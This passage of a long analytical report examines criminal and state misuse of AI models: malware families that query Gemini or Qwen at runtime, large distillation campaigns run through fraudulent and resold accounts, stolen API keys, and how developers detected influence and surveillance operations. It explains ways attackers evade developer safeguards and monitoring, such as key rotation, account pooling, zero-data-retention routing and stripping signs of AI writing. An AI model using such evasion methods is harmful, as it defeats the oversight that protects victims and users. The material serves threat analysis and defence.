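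Much of this gap exists because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable. Some of the rest is probably because the study counts accounts. If the hacktivist who broke into at least 14 organisations had used a single account for the whole campaign, they would be one of the 832 accounts, counted the same as someone who wrote one malicious program and never used it. A small minority of accounts could be responsible for a large share of the victims, but the study has no count of victims to test this.

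The study also ends in March 2026, while the September report covers December 2025 to August 2026, so they overlap by only about four months. Hands-on use of agents may have become more common over the summer. Google's count of flaws that attackers exploited before the software's makers knew about them is consistent with that. Otto reported 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. But that count includes attacks with and without AI, and attackers may have had other reasons to use more of the flaws they already held.

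## Malware that calls a language model by itself

In these intrusions, a person started the agents and could check on them. A few malicious programs instead call a model from the victim's device. They make the first call when the victim opens a file or installs an app, and the attacker may not know it has happened.

These programs contain a request for commands or code rather than the ready-made commands found in conventional malware. The malware uses an API key to send the request to a model, then runs the reply as code or follows it as an instruction. A person writes the request once, and the number of calls then depends on how many devices the malware reaches and how often it sends the request. This most resembles a standing schedule, except that the victim unknowingly starts it.

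An attacker might want malware to call a language model for two reasons. Antivirus programs recognise much malware by comparing it with known samples, and code that the model has just written may not match any of them. A model can also handle conditions that the programmer did not foresee, such as an unfamiliar phone.

### Four malware families

Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025 and described it that November. PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs other malware. It was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it, and one version was meant to do this every hour. But the developer had switched off the self-update function and limited the program's calls to Gemini, and Google concluded that it could not yet compromise a device or a network. Google did not link it to a known group, though the file names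 suggested that its makers were after money.

PROMPTSTEAL is the only one of the four families with documented targets. APT28, a hacking group that Ukraine says is controlled by Russian special services, used it against Ukrainian officials in 2025. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompted a model for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents, ran them without checking them, and sent the results to the attackers. The model was Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. PROMPTSTEAL reached it, probably with stolen keys, through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models from many developers. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, was the first to describe the malware publicly, in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025).

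Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw the malware HONESTCUE in September 2025. It prompted Gemini to write a short program that would download and start another piece of malware. A single user had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, a Google-owned site that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. The samples differed only slightly from one another. Google suspected that one person or a small group was testing an idea, and reported no victims.

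PROMPTSPY is Android malware that ESET, a Slovak security company, discovered in February 2026. Its main function is to let an operator watch and control the phone remotely, which needs no AI. It uses Gemini to keep itself from being closed, because the steps for this differ between phones and a fixed script often fails. PROMPTSPY works as a small agent, sending Gemini a description of the screen, carrying out the tap or swipe it gets back, and repeating this until Gemini reports success.

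| Family | First public account | Model called | Use against victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google, November 2025 | Gemini | None, still in development |
| PROMPTSTEAL | CERT-UA, July 2025 | Qwen, through Hugging Face | Emails to Ukrainian officials |
| HONESTCUE | Google, February 2026 | Gemini | None known, probably an experiment |
| PROMPTSPY | ESET, February 2026 | Gemini | Unconfirmed, but a website distributed it |

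### Recovered software as evidence

Outsiders can check whether malware uses a language model without relying only on the developer's logs, because copies of the malware remain on victims' devices, in email attachments and on VirusTotal. Anyone with a copy can find out which model it calls and what prompts it sends, then run it on an isolated computer to see what it does with the reply. By contrast, outsiders could not examine the traffic behind GTG-1002 and had to judge that case largely from Anthropic's account.

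PROMPTSTEAL has had the most independent checking. On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA learned that someone posing as a ministry official had emailed Ukrainian government bodies from a compromised account. It named the attached malware LAMEHUG and found at least two more versions, which sent out stolen files in different ways. It identified the same Qwen model and host that Google named four months later, and linked the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence. Its parent agency, SSSCIP, published an English notice, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), on 28 July.

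Google dates its discovery to June, so it may have seen the malware before CERT-UA did. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the two names as the same software in its entry *LAMEHUG* (2026) and credits CERT-UA with identifying it first. In *From Prompt to Payload*, analysts at the software company Splunk also examined the program and captured the model's replies.

ESET and Google Threat Intelligence Group disagree about part of how PROMPTSPY uses Gemini. ESET found that Gemini had one minor job, and that the model and the instruction were fixed in the code. In May 2026, Google credited ESET with discovering the malware but reported that the program supplied the goal separately from the main instruction. Google concluded that the malware's developers probably meant Gemini to handle other tasks on the phone as well. Both companies analysed the same kind of sample, so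 another analyst with a copy could test their interpretations.

Published samples can also expose mistakes in a developer's own reports. Google's May report describes HONESTCUE as malware that uses Gemini to help disguise its own code, which is how Google had earlier described PROMPTFLUX. The February report is more reliable on this point because it reproduces HONESTCUE's prompts, which don't request help with disguising code.

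A malware sample alone doesn't show whether anyone has used it. In August 2025, ESET reported discovering PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-driven ransomware. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, PromptLock was a prototype by university researchers that ESET had mistaken for an active threat.

ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any customer's device and said it might be a proof of concept. But someone in Argentina had uploaded four samples to VirusTotal, and the malware was linked to a Spanish-language website that imitated an American bank. ESET thought this pointed to a financially motivated campaign, probably aimed at Argentina. Notes in the code suggested that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment.

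The developer's logs could help settle such doubts. If thousands of phones had called Gemini with PROMPTSPY's key, Google would probably have seen calls from thousands of network addresses. Google has not published such a count for any of the three malware families that called Gemini.

### Disabling the key

Malware that depends on a hosted model gives defenders an advantage they don't have against ordinary malware. If every copy uses the same key, the company running the model can cut them all off by disabling that key, without finding any infected devices. Google disabled the assets associated with both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. After the PROMPTFLUX case, it also strengthened its classifiers and trained Gemini to refuse requests like those the malware made. Google could not do the same for PROMPTSTEAL, whose calls went through Hugging Face.

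The effect of cutting off the model depends on how much the malware needs it. Without the model's replies, PROMPTSTEAL would have no commands to run, and HONESTCUE would have no code for its next step. PROMPTFLUX would only stop changing. PROMPTSPY would be easier to close, but its operators could still watch and control the phone.

Keys also help analysts find unknown malware. For *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne searched a year of VirusTotal files for text formatted like an API key. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so an embedded key is weak evidence of bad intent.

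The researchers therefore also searched for prompts, and used another model to flag those that looked malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest malware that calls a language model. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* concludes that MalTerminal was almost certainly a non-hostile experiment, partly because it could also write a report analysing the malware it produced.

A fixed request can be a behavioural signature even when it looks innocent. HONESTCUE's requests resemble ordinary programming questions, and Google acknowledged that they would probably not seem malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware. A classifier scoring one call at a time would probably let them through. But once analysts have a sample of the malware, the AI developer can search for the same wording in calls from many places, if it has stored the calls' content.

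Companies can watch their own networks for these calls. Splunk's *Analytics Story* notes that the kind of traffic PROMPTSTEAL sends to Hugging Face is abnormal in most businesses. Calls to Gemini are presumably harder to spot in an office where staff use Google's AI every day.

### Replaceable keys and local models

PROMPTSPY's developers seem to have expected to lose their Gemini API key. ESET found that the malware can receive a key from the operators' server, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators can replace the key without reinstalling anything on the phone. Disabling a key therefore stops the malware's calls to Gemini only until the operators get another, and stolen keys are sold on a black market. If the disabled key was stolen, the customer it belongs to also loses service.

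QUIETVAULT, another program described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 report, steals software developers' login tokens. It also uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. The tools' calls to a language model would normally appear under the victim's own account, so the attacker has no separate API key for anyone to disable.

Malware that runs its model locally needs no hosted account. PromptLock, the university prototype, worked this way, but Recorded Future found no confirmed case of malware that brought its own model onto a victim's machine. Model size is one likely reason. PROMPTSTEAL used a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up about 64 gigabytes, far too much for an email attachment.

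A model's size is less of an obstacle in a data centre. In September 2026, Google reported that hackers linked to China were running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). The hackers used the victims' computing power and were less exposed to outside monitoring, so detection depends mainly on the victim and the cloud company.

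### Google's "new operational phase"

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that malware that calls a language model by itself marked a "new operational phase of AI abuse". It listed five families, two of which, PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock, were experimental. It had seen the other three in real operations, but FRUITSHELL merely contained text meant to mislead AI-based security tools. The evidence for a new phase therefore consisted of PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT.

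Several security specialists were unimpressed. Tony Gee told Assured Intelligence (2025) that PROMPTFLUX "doesn't work" because Gemini lacks the knowledge to evade antivirus software. Martin Kraemer of the security training company KnowBe4 expected QUIETVAULT and PromptLock to have little or no effect on defenders for now. More than half of the leading antivirus scanners already detected QUIETVAULT.

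Recorded Future rates AI malware on a five-level maturity scale. It put PROMPTFLUX at the lowest level, "Experimenting", and PROMPTSTEAL at the third, because a state group had built it into a real attack. It also complained that many announcements of a "first-ever" AI attack were based on weak evidence.

PROMPTSTEAL's requests to the language model are fixed and always ask for the same few tasks, which an ordinary script could have done. In this important respect the malware is crude, although Splunk called it unusually sophisticated and wrote that it adapts its behaviour. Using a model mainly kept the finished commands out of the file, where antivirus software might have recognised them, but it also made the attackers depend on an outside company that could block their access.

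Google was right that a state group had used such malware against real targets, but a few programs with little demonstrated effect are weak evidence of a new phase. Google Threat Intelligence Group was more restrained in February 2026, writing that experimental AI malware had not transformed the threat, although the group expected more such experiments.

The two later families used the model for more useful work. HONESTCUE sent Gemini a harmless-looking request to write a working part of the attack. PROMPTSPY used a model to respond to what was on the screen, which is a clearer technical reason to use one than PROMPTSTEAL had. Neither family has a confirmed victim, so neither strengthens the evidence of harm.

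Other samples from this period were of mixed quality. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two programs that called a model, according to Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026). The AI feature in one, an information stealer, didn't work, and Unit 42 called it "AI theater". The other used a model to assess whether a computer seemed safe to attack before installing its malware.

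*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (Unit 42, 2026) gives the broadest count. It covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, only 12 of which (3%) turned up on customers' devices. Palo Alto's software blocked all 12 using existing methods. The other samples were mostly research code, security tests, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

This is good evidence that public collections exaggerate the threat, but it shows little about malware that calls a model by itself. The device records end in June 2025, before HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY appeared. None of the 12 samples belonged to the four families, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the samples as calling a model while running. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a model had probably helped to write. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs. That conclusion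 fits FunkSec but not PROMPTSPY, which gets its next action from Gemini.

Researchers at the security company Expel reached a similar view of the threat from more recent attacks. In *AI malware*, Scholes (2026) writes that AI-generated malware is real but detectable, and that the most widespread claims don't hold up. A research prototype suggests this could change. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a demonstration program that uses easily accessible models to spread between devices and learns as it goes.

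Attackers also have a practical reason not to put model calls inside malware. Every copy that reaches a victim may give investigators the request, the name of the model and sometimes a working API key. An attacker who runs an agent from a private server keeps all of these off the victim's machine, which may be one reason so few malware families that call a model have been found.

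## Model-copying campaigns, resold access and stolen keys

Malware that calls a model may send only a few requests from each infected device, while the largest automated misuse disclosed so far, by number of calls, has involved tens of millions a month. The companies accused of it wanted the replies mainly to train their own models.

### Legitimate and illicit distillation

Distillation is an ordinary training method. A developer asks a capable "teacher" model questions, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to answer the same way. This takes less time and computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

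Companies often distil models openly. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. DeepSeek published the results and lets others distil R1 too. Google sells distillation as a cloud service, and Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Bloomberg that his company also improves its models this way.

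The dispute over distillation is about permission. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses "distillation attack" more loosely, for unauthorised copying by private companies and researchers around the world. A university group that broke Google's terms with a single paid account might count as an attacker under Google's usage but not under Anthropic's.

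In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign while it was running, and Google did not name a culprit. A garden shop with an automated pipeline could send as many requests in nine nights, so volume alone probably didn't reveal the campaign.

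### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic's figures are much larger. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of prompting Claude more than 16 million times through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). An exchange is a request and its reply, equivalent to one API call.

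The September report has totals for five companies. The last column below is calculated from them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
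| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the campaigns. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was about half as large. Alibaba's campaign was the largest by both total and daily rate. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, so it could generate more exchanges in one day than the dating-app network did in two weeks.

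Anthropic's June and September figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. Going from 29 million exchanges to 151 million by the end of July would take at least 122 million more, or about 41 days at the peak rate. Either the campaign ran close to its peak for much of the summer, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

The counts also don't show how much anyone copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research infrastructure. Anthropic wrote that in its own experiments, it could improve a student model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested, but it did not publish the results. It also warned that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student.

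Two more companies appear in the report without totals. One of them, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had logged them through apps and routing services. It didn't need to send Claude any requests for that part of its training data. The original users were asking for their own purposes, so their calls would not have looked like distillation.

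According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax wanted to harvest the conversations. It is some evidence of that, but a reseller might also offer only American models because its customers can't easily buy them elsewhere.

### Customers who thought they were using another model

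Anthropic found that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

DeepSeek did the same with selected users who reached its models through coding tools. Xiaomi seems to have answered its customers' requests with its own models, then replayed their saved sessions through Claude to produce training data.

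In these cases, a person may have typed the original request, but sent it to a different company. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise gave Moonshot's Kimi internal code and working login details, which Moonshot passed to Anthropic. DeepSeek relayed requests that exposed logins for a Russian government database. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that this could happen.

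In China, the story was about privacy as well as copying. The headline of Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) is about Chinese models leaking Chinese users' data. Copying a model doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk, as Google Threat Intelligence Group had written of distillation attacks in February, but a campaign that takes its questions from customers' conversations does.

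### Replies from China and doubts elsewhere

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report, and DeepSeek had not answered a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper covered the June accusation.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American government rather than to Anthropic. In early September, the NSA, CISA and FBI had published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory accusing six companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that the ministry called the allegations groundless, described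 distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and objected to calling it an attack.

The ministry is right that distillation is a neutral technique, and "attack" is a loaded word for something that often consists of asking questions and saving the answers. But Anthropic also complained about fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen keys, and the ministry's point doesn't address those. In July, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, defended distillation as a way of learning but thought companies that broke contracts or violated privacy should be held responsible.

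Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, told the Global Times in June that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the companies it accused. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, since all of those companies are its competitors.

The accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model is the least supported by public evidence. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

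The three agencies repeated the claim in September, but Anthropic's report published that month doesn't support it. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable. The report describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards. The agencies may have had other evidence.

Their advisory also appears to contain a mistake about DeepSeek. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

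At the end of September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The case against Moonshot no longer depends on one developer's records, although both accusers compete with it.

### How little one account shows

The published totals are surprisingly small per account. Alibaba's campaign averaged at most about 860 exchanges per account on its busiest day, far fewer than the 12,000 calls that the garden shop makes in a night. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 requests a day. Accounts in Moonshot's ten-day relay averaged about 56 requests each, or fewer than six a day, which is less than many people type into a chat window.

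Some accounts were no doubt much busier than others, but a per-account call limit high enough not to block the garden shop would still have missed most of this traffic. Only someone who could see that thousands of accounts belonged together could have detected the campaigns.

Much of the difficulty comes from proxy resellers, which sell access to a model through accounts they control, so the developer doesn't see the real user. In China, people call them "transfer stations". They serve customers in countries where American developers don't offer their models, and some attract other customers with discounts. Anthropic wrote that resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards.

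A reseller can put many customers in one account. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. An investigator who summarised the account as a whole would be treating these customers as one person, and could easily miss that hour.

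Resellers also spread one customer's requests over many accounts, as happened with Moonshot's traffic. They can do this while also putting several customers' requests through the same account. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Attackers use similar arrangements. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that one Chinese-linked hacking group had tried to use a publicly available program that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them. Another had software for pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. Google warned that pooling can hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring. If registration is automatic, a banned group can regain access as soon as its program opens another account.

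Any company that builds a chatbot on Claude sends its customers' requests through its own account, and legitimate routing services do the same for many companies at once, so having many users behind one API key is not suspicious in itself. An honest intermediary's traffic can look like a reseller's until someone finds out who the customers are.

Resellers sometimes cheat their customers as well. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

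### Stolen keys

Unlike a fake account, the account behind a stolen API key is real, with valid payment details and an owner who has a history of honest use. The thief can sell the key or run work at the owner's expense while hiding behind the owner's name.

The hacktivist in GTG-50029 did this for a month, mixing the requests with the owners' own traffic. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The account name alone would have made the key's owner look like the attacker.

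Anthropic considers GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor, the clearest sign so far that criminals deliberately target the companies around AI models. The actor had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one case, it stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums.

The actor then targeted an AI vendor, tricking an automated test environment into revealing the vendor's keys to several developers' models. From then on, the actor used those keys to run its attacks, including further attacks on the vendor. A later campaign from the same infrastructure targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic stressed that every key in these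 cases came from a customer and that nobody had broken into its own systems.

Owners often leak keys by accident, in public code or inside a published app. Attackers also steal keys through software that the owners trust. In March 2026, a criminal group claimed responsibility for planting credential-stealing code in several widely used programs, including one that connects companies to models from different developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought this could have exposed a considerable number of API keys.

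Suppose a thief used the garden shop's API key to make 500 calls a night. The shop's traffic would rise by about 4%, which the owner could attribute to new products. The content of the calls would be more revealing, since a shop that has only asked for descriptions of rakes has no obvious reason to ask about another company's network. Content would be a weak clue if the key belonged to a security firm, which might ask such questions in its normal work.

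### Privacy and patterns over time

A developer can compare an account's requests with its past behaviour only if it has kept a record of that behaviour. Under zero data retention, it keeps none of the content. A hospital, bank or law firm may want this because its requests contain patients' records or clients' secrets, and the developer can't later leak data it never stored. But this also means that investigators can't read the requests.

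The developer can still run a classifier on each call, and it has to count calls to bill for them. But it can't go back to earlier requests when a new clue turns up, such as a prompt recovered from malware. The arrangement most hinders investigations of campaigns whose individual requests look innocent.

A case from Anthropic's biology section shows how people can exploit this. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for virus research at a military institute. Investigators linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of their requests. But its developers did their own work through accounts outside that arrangement, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about the platform.

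Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention, and when Claude would probably refuse a request, the platform began sending it to other companies' models instead. Anthropic concluded that offering powerful biology models safely will require checking who the users are and storing at least some data.

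The privacy argument is just as concrete. The engineer whose login details Moonshot relayed had never agreed to give them to Anthropic, yet Anthropic could describe them in a public report months later. Stored content presumably helped Anthropic discover the relay, but it also left working passwords with a company the engineer didn't know was involved.

A developer could keep only timings, volumes and classifier scores. Those records might reveal a burst of activity or a daily schedule, but they wouldn't show that two accounts were using the same unusual wording. Investigators also couldn't check whether a high score was a mistake.

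### Responses and what they cost legitimate users

Banning accounts one by one does little against an organisation that has thousands. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and then act against all of that organisation's accounts together. This is more effective when the attribution is right, but a wrong attribution affects more people. The risk is greatest in shared pools, where some customers may be uninvolved in the campaign.

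Anthropic also blocks requests when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign, and bans the accounts behind them. Its description of these measures includes no figure for legitimate users blocked by mistake, so outsiders can't judge how much disruption the measures cause.

Identity checks are a less drastic step. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Honest customers who pass lose some time and privacy. Using a VPN for ordinary reasons may trigger a check, and people without suitable documents could lose access altogether.

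The checks are also less useful against some of the abuse described here. The rightful owner of a stolen key would pass them even if a thief was using the key. GTG-50020 ran an automated system that got accounts through identity verification on exchanges and marketplaces, so at least some criminals can already defeat such checks elsewhere.

Country restrictions affect many people who are doing nothing dangerous. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it calls adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

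Some of Anthropic's other measures change the product for everyone. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes its replies less valuable as training data. The summaries also give less information to honest developers who read the reasoning to find out why a program went wrong. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also limited how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of some conversations.

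NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts that use their maximum allowance as soon as they open, or that do as much work as a whole company. These signs would catch a careless distiller, but also a legitimate new customer, such as a garden shop running a large job on its first night. The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and routing services to compare what they see, because campaigns spread their requests across all of them. In one campaign, Zhipu used Claude mainly to grade answers it had collected from another American developer's model. Such comparisons could also pass information about innocent customers between companies.

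The agencies' most contentious recommendation is that developers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is less useful. Google already has defences that can degrade the performance of a student model. The changes must be secret, because a distiller who notices them can discard the answers or switch accounts. A legitimate customer under suspicion would therefore get worse answers without knowing it. A shop owner might publish 4,000 slightly wrong product descriptions, for example, whereas they would notice an account ban and could complain promptly.

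## How each campaign was discovered and how far the reports can be trusted

Banning an account, checking a customer's identity and secretly weakening a model's replies all depend on someone first noticing that something is wrong. The developers' reports give less detail about how that happened than about what investigators found afterwards. The table compares the first signals in nine cases reported by Anthropic and OpenAI. "Not disclosed" means the developer has not published that information.

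| Campaign | What gave it away | Who noticed | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | Sustained suspicious activity | Anthropic | Up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack activity |
| GTG-54002, French article network | Near-identical articles on its sites within three minutes | Anthropic | Sites set up in mid-2025 |
| GTG-54004, Kenyan posts | A returning operator on ChatGPT | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
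| GTG-04001, Central African radio | Tip, original clue not disclosed | INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner | Not disclosed |
| GTG-54006, Bangladeshi fake news | Not disclosed ("internal investigations") | Anthropic | Not disclosed |
| GTG-84005, Malaysian election platform | Not disclosed ("internal detections") | Anthropic | Not disclosed, though its news site dates from May 2026 |
| "No Bell", African politics | Tip, original clue not disclosed | Meta | Not disclosed |
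| "Date Bait", romance scam | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Reseller platform for virus researchers | One blocked request | Anthropic's biology classifier | Not disclosed |

The time between first known activity and discovery is public only for GTG-1002. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination in the French network on 11 September 2025, but its report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. If investigators noticed the matching articles that day, the network's account apparently stayed open for at least eleven more weeks. Alternatively, 11 September may only be the date of the articles, and investigators may have found them later.

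The clue was matching articles on public websites rather than anything in the API traffic. Anyone comparing the sites could have noticed the articles, but only Anthropic could see the Claude account that had produced them.

Anthropic says it explains how it discovered the activity in each of its nine influence cases, but most of the explanations are very short. Two cases began with outside tips and one with the matching French articles. For the other six, Anthropic mentions only internal detections or investigations, which could mean a classifier, a payment record or an employee's suspicion.

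Developers have good reason to keep some detection signals secret, because operators adapt to the ones that become public. After people online had spent months discussing long dashes as a sign of AI writing, OpenAI found a scam network removing them from its texts. The "No Bell" user did the same, and OpenAI reports that one of that user's articles appeared on a Ghanaian news site with the dashes missing and a sentence left garbled. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning which detection methods work best.

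### The radio operation in Bangui

The investigative groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the Central African network, GTG-04001, and their reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then linked the Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, to Politology, the influence branch of the Wagner Group and its successor, Africa Corps. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service is thought to have taken control of Politology in late 2023.

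Besides writing radio scripts, the operator used Claude to draft employment contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and a three-strikes procedure for dismissing them. When Claude pointed out that the staff scoring was politically weighted, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. The operation also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry and tracked opposition politicians. It offered places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime for Russian material on the national broadcaster.

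Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then attributed claims to anonymous sources instead.

Most of the radio material would have been hard to recognise as part of a covert operation from the text alone. The operator told Claude to remove signs of machine writing, and the scripts read like the work of a local journalist with strong views about France. A real journalist could have asked for the same scripts. They were part of a covert operation because of who was paying for the station and directing its staff, which outside investigators had already been looking into.

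### Patterns, tips and a blocked request

In October 2025, OpenAI said its approach "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". The published clues mostly fit this description.

Several of the clues involve timing. The French articles appeared within three minutes of one another. GTG-1002's operators worked Chinese office hours, as did the users in "Silver Lining Playbook", a small OpenAI case in which people posing as consultants drafted flattering job offers to American officials and policy analysts. Repetition is another common clue, as with the Kenyan operator's batches of exactly 50 posts.

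Shared infrastructure can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Anthropic saw the same commercial VPN connection in two of its three linked cases involving Chinese police and state security. A customer used a reseller account to draft a grant application on the smallpox family of viruses, and that account had logins from the same proxies as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

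These patterns clearly helped investigators connect accounts and identify operators, but it is less clear that they prompted the investigations. An investigator who already suspects an account will find its hours of activity and recurring phrases, and may then give them prominence in the report even if the first clue was something else.

Outside tips are the best-documented way that developers first learned of a campaign. Tips led them to the Kenyan, Central African and "No Bell" cases, the scam network in Poipet, the Telegram bot for romance scammers and the first five state-linked groups that OpenAI reported in 2024. The tips came from other AI and technology companies, independent researchers and investigative groups.

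Most outsiders can report only what they can see, such as a strange news site or a scam message. They would not see a daily briefing on dissidents that a program sends to an official. Anthropic's September report does not credit an outside tip in any of its surveillance cases, so the developer's own monitoring may be the only realistic way to find such a pipeline.

The virus researchers' platform is the main exception to the rule about patterns, because the investigation began with one blocked request. The application proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had already blocked every related exchange. Without that investigation, the platform would have kept running after the block stopped that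 one application.

A single request is most useful as a warning sign in fields where one request can be alarming on its own. The biology classifier let the smallpox-family application through because it focused on weakening a virus, and the classifier also did little to stop two researchers working on toxins. Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to judge an expert's intentions.

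Some operators also gave themselves away. One "Date Bait" worker asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation. Iranian propaganda officials used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but repeatedly named their institutions in conversations with Claude. The operators described in threat reports may therefore be more careless than those who remain undetected.

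### After the bans

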